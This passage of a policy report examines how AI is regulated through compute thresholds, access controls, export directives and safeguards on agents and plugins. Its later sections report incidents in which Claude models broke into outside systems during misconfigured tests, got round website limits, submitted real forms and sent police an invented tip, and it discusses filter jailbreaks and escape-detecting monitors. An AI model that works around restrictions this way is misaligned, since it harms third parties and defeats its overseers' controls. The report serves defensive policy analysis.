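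A scaffold or plugin is not a frontier model, and a company that only writes scaffolds is not a frontier developer. Agents still matter under the law because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model cannot do that without a scaffold, so a developer that takes the definition seriously has to consider scaffolds. The law is less clear about what happens when a developer adds powerful tools to its own old model. The developer's published framework has to explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, which leaves much of that decision to the developer.

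New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that replaced the ban with disclosure duties close to those in California's SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers the same kind of large developer as SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act applies to a third party's scaffold only through the risks that the model's developer has to consider.

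Anderljung and colleagues had discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. Neither state adopted licensing, but both took up another of the group's proposals, to let governments see what developers are doing.

### What a count of operations can miss

Critics call the thresholds arbitrary, and the tenfold difference between Europe's and America's, for roughly the same purpose, makes them harder to defend. BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, but how good a proxy it is depends on how efficiently developers use their compute, which keeps changing. The Chinese company Moonshot AI says that the architecture of Kimi K3, the model it released in July 2026, delivers about 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute as its predecessor's. If that held for a whole training run, a developer could match an older model at the 10<sup>26</sup>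 threshold with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer would have no obligations under SB 53, but its model would still be in the EU's tier.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the compute count even less reliable, because the new model benefits from compute that somebody else used. Small specialised models also escape rules based on compute. Anderljung and colleagues describe researchers who asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find and received over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues left such systems out of their definition because, they argued, narrower rules would suit them better.

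The usual reply is that a threshold only determines which models need closer examination. Anderljung and colleagues proposed compute as an initial way to find models worth testing, and said the scope should later reflect other features, such as the quality of the training data. The EU lets providers rebut its presumption, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027. The reply is convincing for rules that require testing and disclosure, because the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only has to run some tests and write a report. It was much less convincing for entry 4E091, where BIS used the same number to decide whether it would presumptively refuse an export to most of the world.

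Gains made after training, which barely change the count, are harder to address. Anderljung and colleagues cite a research group that gave a language model internet access, the ability to run code and remote control of an automated laboratory. The group reported that the resulting agent was in some cases willing to plan and carry out workable syntheses of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues proposed repeating the risk assessment whenever a new technique of this sort appears, and updating the safeguards to match. A developer can do both while the model runs only on its own servers. Once the weights are public, it can still repeat the assessment but cannot update the safeguards on copies that others have downloaded.

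### Weights that anyone can download

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports scores close to those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two leading American models, on popular benchmarks. But an independent British test found that its cyber abilities were far behind those of the most advanced models and that its mathematics also lagged.

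This makes it hard to give a single figure for the distance between open and closed models. AISI's trends report put it at four to eight months in December 2025. K3's benchmark scores suggest that the gap in general ability had not widened by the following summer, but the cyber result suggests a longer lag in hacking, one of the areas that worry governments most. The gap in hacking matters more for model-level rules. If closed models keep their lead there, controls on them only give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before the same ability becomes free to download, and nobody can be sure how long the lead will last.

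None of the three instruments does much to control a release like K3. Entry 4E091 would have exempted the weights once Moonshot published them. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, but that does not remove the copies people already have. SB 53 could require a report from Moonshot if K3's training passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations, though its fines would apply only if the company's revenue also exceeded $500 million.

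The US rule's exemption for open weights left the least controllable models uncontrolled. This is defensible for weights already on the internet, since requiring a licence for them would burden honest exporters and stop nobody else. But the exemption also covered models that developers had yet to publish. According to AGORA's copy of the rule, none of the data-centre conditions should prevent the intentional publication of weights. A company could therefore need a licence to send weights to one customer abroad but not to publish them for everyone. Testing before the first release is the only model-level control that can work on open weights, and the EU's tier is the only one of the three that requires it for them.

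A stricter American rule would also not have constrained a developer in Beijing, except through controls on chips. White House officials have accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware and of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that the company had not publicly responded. The release also split the American industry. About 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, backed a letter asking Washington not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, arguing that such models help innovation and security research and let companies run AI on their own systems. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Most of these companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but downloadable models do help defenders, as the example of the security team with a frozen model showed.

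K3's size limits the damage for now. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires a server with many expensive chips. Most people who want to use it will have to go through a company that hosts it, and Moonshot's licence reflects the power this gives hosts. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, a business with annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. The condition applies to hosts that give customers meaningful control over the model's inputs or training data, but not to finished products that embed the model in a particular feature or scaffold. Moonshot presumably chose these terms to protect its income, but a government that could not recall the weights might well start by regulating the same companies.

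## Rules that apply to access through APIs and cloud services

Moonshot can set terms for the companies that host Kimi K3, but it cannot see or stop what someone does with a private copy. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers receives every request, so it can identify the user, read the request before the model answers, and close the account afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI relied on such checks to sell their strongest cyber abilities to some customers and withhold them from others. The US government also tried twice to license access, first to a model and later to computing power.

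### One model sold as two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Anthropic's system card calls them "two configurations" of one model. They share the same weights but differ in their classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and responses and can stop the main model from answering.

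Anthropic said at launch that Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When they detect one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic turned off the cyber classifiers for the Mythos partners. It also planned a programme for biologists that would turn off the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cyber ones on. One set of weights can therefore serve several groups of customers, each with access to different capabilities.

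Anthropic has moved these boundaries several times. At first it sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, a restriction it admitted was broader than it wanted. By the time it released Fable 5.1 in September, the biology filters fired 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions. Fable 5.1 could also search for software vulnerabilities for any user, but it could not write code to exploit them.

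OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme had three levels in May 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a security team that wants to confirm it has fixed a published vulnerability. At the default level, GPT-5.5 declines to write the attack and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. A verified defender gets a demonstration of the attack that runs against a test server. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run the attack against a live machine. OpenAI reserved it for vetted customers with specialised work such as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission.

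OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. It trained a later restricted model, introduced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* (published on 5 November 2026), to find and test exploitable vulnerabilities. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), this model outperforms the public GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Someone who defeats Astra's filters therefore still has a weaker hacking tool than the restricted model. Anthropic's arrangement depends much more on filters, because someone who defeats all of Fable's filters has Mythos.

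### What each check catches and misses

A defender and an attacker can send a model the same request, and an identity check supplies some of the context needed to tell them apart. For this reason, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that cyber risk depends on the user as well as the model. OpenAI verifies individuals automatically and wants objective criteria for access, so that its staff do not have to decide who deserves to defend themselves.

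Customer verification checks discourage people who need to stay anonymous, and they make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. They do little about a verified employee who turns to crime. A thief who steals a verified account can also get past them, which is why OpenAI requires its most trusted users to use phishing-resistant login protection. A provider may also verify one fact about a customer, such as their employer, without knowing another that later matters, such as their nationality.

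Filters apply to everyone, including unverified customers. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, and found none. But AISI, the British testing body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Because filters cannot detect a user's purpose, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the filters then usually unlocks only behaviour that would have done little harm.

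The margin mostly affects honest people. Anthropic said at the launch that the filters fired in under 5% of sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 is malicious and that the filters catch 99% of those. At a 5% rate, the filters would interrupt 50,000 of every million sessions, and only 99 of those, or about one in 500, would involve an attacker. As long as attackers are rare, a provider cannot sensibly close every account that trips a filter. Sending the flagged request to a weaker model disrupts honest users much less.

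Monitoring can catch misuse that filters miss because they judge each request separately, such as a harmful task that someone has divided into innocent-looking parts. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through cloud companies. The records help it find such misuse and design better filters. However, monitoring often finds misuse only after the model has helped, and many businesses do not want a supplier to keep their confidential data.

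OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its most permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain. It had the same concern about customers who come through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about who is using the model and why. Anthropic's later compromise is to store the records in cloud storage that the customer controls, and by default the customer does any human review. This should work reasonably well against a rogue employee or a stolen login, but it is weaker when the customer itself is the attacker. Anthropic planned to phase this in from the autumn, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

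### Copying and resale

A customer can use an API to copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Anthropic says that distillers often operate on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. Each account may look ordinary, so the provider has to notice what the accounts have in common. Identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, and Fable's classifiers send suspected distillation requests to Opus. Fable 5.1 also blocked a known method of extracting the model's record of its reasoning, at first only for new accounts.

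These defences make copying slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to end it, because a distiller's questions can resemble those of a large legitimate customer. UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating* notes that OpenAI has seen more attempts at misuse, including by groups that want to distill its models. Once a copy exists, the provider can no longer cut off access to the ability by closing its service, because it cannot recall the copy's weights. The copier can also leave out the safeguards.

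Resale is harder to define, because much of it is normal business. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current public version as available directly and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Software companies then build the model into their own products. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that people can reach a model through internal tools, sales platforms or agents without logging in to it. The model's provider may know only which company pays for access.

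When access is resold, an access rule works only as well as each reseller's checks. A verified customer could also sell its access privately to someone who would have failed the check. Monitoring might reveal a single account that behaves like many unrelated people, but a business with thousands of staff could look much the same. Providers can require resellers by contract to identify their customers and can cut off those that don't, though this creates more paperwork for every intermediary.

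### The June 2026 directive

The checks described so far were the companies' own. An executive order of 2 June 2026 let developers cooperate voluntarily with the US government on releasing advanced models. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department, which had heard of a possible way around some of Fable's safeguards.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreign persons inside the country. Anthropic's foreign employees also needed a licence unless they were permanent residents. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce often sends private "is informed" letters,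 which impose a licence requirement immediately. These letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and one that covered every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers within hours. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the reported problem narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a fair and transparent process set by statute.

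Anthropic was defending its main product, and officials saw the dispute differently. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who described the letter as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. It argued that the directive went beyond the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

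Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but kept the licence requirement for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first because the government knew who would use it. On the same day, another AI developer announced that, at the government's request, it would first release its new models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

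The third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes its wording, which covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Fable returned on 1 July. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick explained that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

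Anthropic had added a stricter cyber filter, which flagged more harmless coding requests than before. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards for testing. The restriction that Legion wanted the court to strike down was withdrawn a week after Legion filed its complaint.

### Whether an answer is an export

American export law covers physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Sending technology abroad is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as an export to that person's home country. The first rule covers a user in Paris and the second covers a French student in Boston, but both apply only if the user receives something controlled.

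When someone uses Fable, the weights, architecture and source code stay on the provider's servers, and the user receives only an answer. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling, one of which is the weights. Weights are the easiest of the three to treat as technology, but because ordinary API users never receive them, a control on weights would mostly restrict foreign employees, possibly including those needed to fix the safeguards.

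The second possibility is the model's answers. An answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might be technology, and the user plainly receives it. This theory avoids the problem of the weights, but it does not fit the letter well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter named the two models but did not identify which controlled items their answers would help anyone to make. A rule about particular answers would also give little reason to stop a foreign accountant from using Fable on a spreadsheet.

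The third is any use of the running model, which is what the letter restricted. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as extending the law to "the mere usage" of AI models. This restriction conflicts with what Commerce had told companies for years. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq (2026), cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Many companies relied on these opinions, which remained on the agency's website after the June letter. A 2016 BIS rule supports the same view, since it does not treat potential access to technology as a release unless that access reveals the technology.

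Congress also seemed to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items, but the bill was still pending when the letter went out. The bill is good evidence of how lawmakers understood the law, though not proof, since legislatures sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access could slowly release the technology inside a model if a foreign laboratory can reproduce much of the model from enough of its answers, a process called distillation. *Harvard Law Review* counters that the export rules treat source code, which programmers write, differently from object code, which computers run. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed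 export.

This is a strong legal answer, but it is less convincing as a description of the risk, since Anthropic reports copying on an industrial scale. Even if distillation justified some control, it would justify one on bulk querying by suspected laboratories, not the requirement that a single foreign engineer get a licence to ask one question.

Commerce cited two sources of authority, both of which give it some discretion. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities provide a factual basis for concern about military-intelligence use, but finds no precedent for using the second authority to require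 licences from every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

*Harvard Law Review* adds that Anthropic could have argued for the exemption that covers widely published software. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, found the legal framework plausible on its face but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. Treating remote use as an export is the weakest part of the government's case. A narrower order aimed at named foreign customers would have had much more precedent.

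### Licensing the use of computing power

A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 regulates a different kind of remote access and largely avoids this difficulty. Earlier chip controls dealt mainly with where chips went, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in a data centre elsewhere. The new rule also covers how the chips are used for customers after they arrive.

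According to National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides or will provide a restricted company with access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The computing power can be at one data centre or spread across linked ones that share resources or work. Restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of a group of countries that includes China.

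Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is roughly 15,800 units. Twelve million units is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s.

At full speed, 750 H100s would need about five months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. Real training runs take longer. Running an existing model takes far less computing power. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of about 18 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, so a company with just under 750 chips could hold around 40 copies. The rule therefore makes it much harder to train a leading model on rented chips than to use a published one.

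Both the exporter and the data centre have to know their customers. The data centre is expected to check who its clients are and who ultimately owns them, including clients that come through an intermediary. The exporter must obtain and keep records of those checks if it wants to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. BIS treats a data centre's refusal to supply enough information as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Exporters must also tell recipients that a later change to a restricted use will need permission.

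A data centre can therefore need a licence just because it takes on a new client, even if it moves no chips. Centres that already served restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing used only for certain commercial recommendation systems is exempt if the parties file with BIS.

Legally, the chip is still the controlled item and the service is its end use, so BIS did not have to argue that renting out a chip is an export, as it had in effect argued about Fable in June. It could not easily have used this method in June, because a foreign user who sends a prompt to an American server receives no chip. The November approach is also more precise, since it depends on the customer's ownership and a stated amount of computing, whereas the June letter applied to nearly everyone who was not American. But it relies on data centres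 to report honestly on their paying clients, and a client may hide its owners behind a company registered elsewhere.

### Weighing control over access

A major advantage of access control over control of published weights is that a provider can reverse both mistaken restrictions and mistaken permissions. Anthropic withdrew Fable within hours, restored it 19 days later and has since loosened its filters.

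Rules on access can also be precise, if the provider has the right information. Filters can block only certain subjects, and the exemption of 26 June restored Mythos to named partners while Fable remained unavailable. But an order about foreign nationals shut out Americans too, because Anthropic had never needed to know its users' citizenship. It could start collecting that information, but millions of users would then have to hand over identity documents so that the government could restrict a few. Requiring checks only for access to the most dangerous abilities, as the trusted-access programmes do, burdens far fewer people.

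CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the June shutdown hurt the people who use these models to protect systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Businesses also had to work out which of their tools called the suspended models and which foreign employees could reach them. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when they suspended access and which model they used instead, and to prepare for similar orders against other models. Companies that had built products on Fable had no part in the dispute and could do little except switch models.

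Control over access also depends heavily on one provider. The June letter applied only to Anthropic's models, although Anthropic said that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Customers also put pressure on a provider that sets its own rules, and their complaints partly led to Fable 5.1's easier terms on data retention. Some of the loosening probably corrected filters that were too strict, but outsiders cannot easily tell a better filter from a weaker one. The government's role in testing helps here. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to every leading developer, which would at least stop customers from moving to whichever provider checks least.

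These checks don't apply to a model whose weights are public, though large-scale users still need chips. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. The complaint is fair where an open model can already do what the provider refuses to do, but weaker for abilities that only the restricted models have. In July, K3 was still far behind the leading models in hacking. As open models improve, providers will have less reason to keep each filter on verified defenders, and a filter that was sensible at a model's launch may protect nobody a year later.

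## Safeguards on agents, plugins and connected services

Providers' filters do not apply to someone who runs published weights at home. But to move money or order laboratory supplies, that person's agent has to go through a bank or supplier, which can run its own checks.

### How an agent calls a plugin

*MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) dates the Model Context Protocol to 2024. Under the protocol, each plugin sends the scaffold a list of the tools it offers, and the scaffold passes the list to the model. To use a tool, the model writes a request containing the tool's name and inputs. A sample request in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* asks a tool called "search" to look for "otters". The scaffold then checks whether the user's settings allow the call, and may ask the user to approve it. If the call goes ahead, the plugin makes its own checks, carries out the action and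 returns the result.

The scaffold and the service behind the plugin can each refuse a call. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol*, an overview for developers, explains that the protocol leaves decisions about permission to the systems responsible for them. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and use them without the user choosing one. It requires every request to carry technical details, such as what the calling program can handle. But it only recommends that a person be able to deny calls, so a scaffold can comply fully without ever asking anyone for approval.

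The July 2026 revision also lets a call pause partway through. According to TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a plugin that needs something only a person can supply, such as a confirmation, sends back a question. The scaffold collects the answer and sends the original call again. The plugin has to recognise the repeat, or it might make the same payment twice. The US National Security Agency warned in May 2026 guidance that the protocol does not directly enforce this. The plugin also has to trust the answer it gets from the scaffold, and a user who wrote the scaffold could have it answer yes every time.

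### What each safeguard stops

Limited permissions keep an agent from doing more than its job requires, whether it makes a mistake or follows instructions hidden in a web page. The user can set limits in the scaffold, and the service can set them in the credential it issues. In the example of the invoicing company, the code-hosting service could issue a credential that lets the agent propose a patch but not put it into use. An engineer could rewrite the scaffold to remove its limits, but the service would still refuse to put the patch into use. The service's limits therefore protect outsiders much better. Neither kind of limit changes what the model can do. *Position* classes limits on tools with the controls that suppress an ability without removing it, so a user who connects the same model to a different service may get the ability back.

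Requiring a person's approval can stop an agent from taking an irreversible action, such as a change to a live database, but only if the scaffold's developer builds in the request and the user reads it. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve about 93% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people who nearly always approve may miss a harmful one. Approval mainly protects users from their own agents, because a user who wants an attack to succeed will approve every step or remove the requests.

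A sandbox, like the one that confines Codex's built-in commands, limits the damage when other safeguards fail. It often cuts off internet access too, and whoever hosts the agent has to maintain it. Sandboxing also reduces the number of requests for human approval, by 84% in Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. But a sandbox works only if it is configured correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. All four tests came from the same outside partner. In tests that Anthropic ran inside its own sandbox software, it found no model that broke through the boundary, though models did use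 some faulty settings.

Logs record what an agent did, so that someone can trace the harm and repair it. The same incidents show how slow this can be. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases, and it published those three in July 2026. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, became known only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. Few companies could afford a search of that size.

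A monitor can act sooner if it reads the record as the agent works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Users who run their own scaffold can delete its logs and leave out such a monitor, but they cannot delete the records that a bank or a code host keeps of their agent's calls.

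Vetting in a store or registry protects honest users from bad plugins. The operator can check who published a plugin, scan its code and remove it after a complaint. A single inspection is not enough, because publishers can change a plugin through updates. In 2025 the security company Koi reported that an email plugin called postmark-mcp worked normally through fifteen versions before an update began sending copies of users' messages to its author. Vetting does little against malicious users, who can write their own plugin or connect to one outside the registry.

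### Identifying agents

Services can apply their own limits better if they know that an agent is calling and who is responsible for it. The Model Context Protocol gives them little help. In Composio's sample, the client information consists of a program name, "my-app", and a version number, both filled in by the program itself. Neither identifies the user or the model.

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed real-time monitoring, activity logs and identifiers that show when an agent is involved. Their *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) developed an identifier attached to a particular running copy of a system, with information such as who deployed it and whether it had caused earlier incidents. A shop could then decide whether to deal with that copy, and someone harmed by it would know whom to contact.

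*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) widened the proposal to shared technical systems and protocols outside the agents themselves. These would attribute actions to an agent or its user, shape how agents deal with other parties, and detect and undo harmful actions. For example, a service could reverse an agent's transaction, much as a bank can reverse a card payment. Chan and colleagues compare this infrastructure with HTTPS, which makes web payments reasonably safe in any browser.

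Because users can run agents on their own machines, *Visibility into AI Agents* also considers seeking help from cloud companies and the services that agents use. An online shop could refuse agents without an identifier, which would give even reluctant users a reason to use one. But the shop would have to tell unidentified agents from human customers, and agents can pose as people. Requiring everyone to prove they are human would solve this but greatly reduce privacy. Identifiers therefore suit banks and laboratories, which already need to know their customers, much better than websites that anyone may read.

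Standards bodies have started working on the same problems. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked for evidence on how to secure agents, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Another NIST centre published a concept paper that month on using existing identity and authorisation standards for agents, so that a company could give an agent its own credentials instead of lending it an employee's. If companies adopt this, their logs should at least distinguish an employee's actions from those of the employee's agent.

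Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and autonomy before deployment, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and tell users what it can do. It also warns that people tend to trust an automated system too readily once it has worked well. Both this framework and the NIST work are voluntary. They can help a careful company make fewer mistakes, and a buyer could write them into a contract, but they place no limits on a user who ignores them.

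### What agent makers disclose

A company choosing an agent often cannot find out which of these safeguards the agent has, or how well they work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collected public information on 30 highly autonomous and widely used agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information on testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a system card (a published account of a product's risks and tests) specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four are made by companies that also train the underlying models.

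The sample leaves out small and new products, whose makers may well disclose less. Companies might also test more than they publish, so the figures measure disclosure better than safety. Even so, a downstream developer's customers can usually read about the model's safety but not the agent's. Tests of the model alone don't show whether the agent asks before deleting a file.

At least six of the products in the index used software or internet addresses that made their traffic look like a person's browsing. Their makers may have done this only so that the agents would work on sites that block automated visitors, but a service cannot apply a rule about agents to visitors it mistakes for people.

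### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. The models ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits in one of Anthropic's own web tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and called the effects minimal. It considered these cases much less severe than the four break-ins it had reported earlier.

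Most of the behaviour was persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. In one run, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic did not discover the 18 July submission until 28 September, a delay the police department called unacceptable.

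The Haiku models are the smallest that Anthropic sells, so a rule triggered by a model's size or its most dangerous abilities would probably have missed this agent. A limit on submitting forms would have stopped it.

Anthropic's most immediate changes were to the environment. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that it also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline, and updated its web tools to detect and block unsafe actions. In Anthropic's tests, the updated tools blocked every reported case, which is encouraging, but future cases may look different. Anthropic is also changing the model by repairing training environments that rewarded the model for working around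 restrictions and extending alignment training to web search and computer use. It could make all these changes at once because it controlled the weights, the scaffold and the web tools.

Thieves who took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in late October used one of the company's own AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes a campaign that began in June and included a fake recruitment process aimed at an engineer. On 20 October the attackers used the engineer's computer and the AI tool to take control of two colleagues' devices, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to reach the wallets. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking unit, and North Korea denied involvement.

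Binance has not said what the tool was or how the attackers used it, according to Head Topics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* (the sum is in Australian dollars), so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thought the use of a victim's own AI tool was new but said the other steps needed no language model. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack* lists overly broad permissions among the ordinary weaknesses he identified.

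Afterwards Binance rebuilt the wallet system, its internal AI tools and its access controls, replaced the affected devices and cancelled the engineers' credentials, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026) reports that the company has since admitted to loosening some staff permissions as it adopted AI during the year. It will now give workers access only to the information their jobs require, and three outside security companies will audit it.

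None of the repairs Binance announced required changing a foundation model's abilities. The model provider's safeguards would also have had trouble here, because requests sent from a trusted employee's computer through a company's own tool could look legitimate. Narrower permissions might not have kept the thieves out, but they would probably have made it harder for them to get from one engineer's laptop to the wallets.

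### Services with physical effects

A few connected services turn a model's output into physical effects that restoring a software backup can't undo. Companies that make DNA to order are the most studied example. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text and receives the DNA by post, so an agent could place an order as easily as a person.

Most large DNA synthesis companies screen orders voluntarily, many of them as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of pathogen and toxin genes. If it finds a close match, a specialist checks who the customer is and whether their work explains the request. The company then ships the order, asks for more information or refuses. Many laboratories study dangerous pathogens to make vaccines, so a match alone is not a reason to refuse.

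American law has mostly dealt with screening through research funding. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. Its framework also covered makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Other rules restrict who may possess or export certain dangerous genetic material, but they don't create a general duty to screen every order. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would create one, and the European Commission had proposed screening rules for sellers in its draft Biotech Act the month before.

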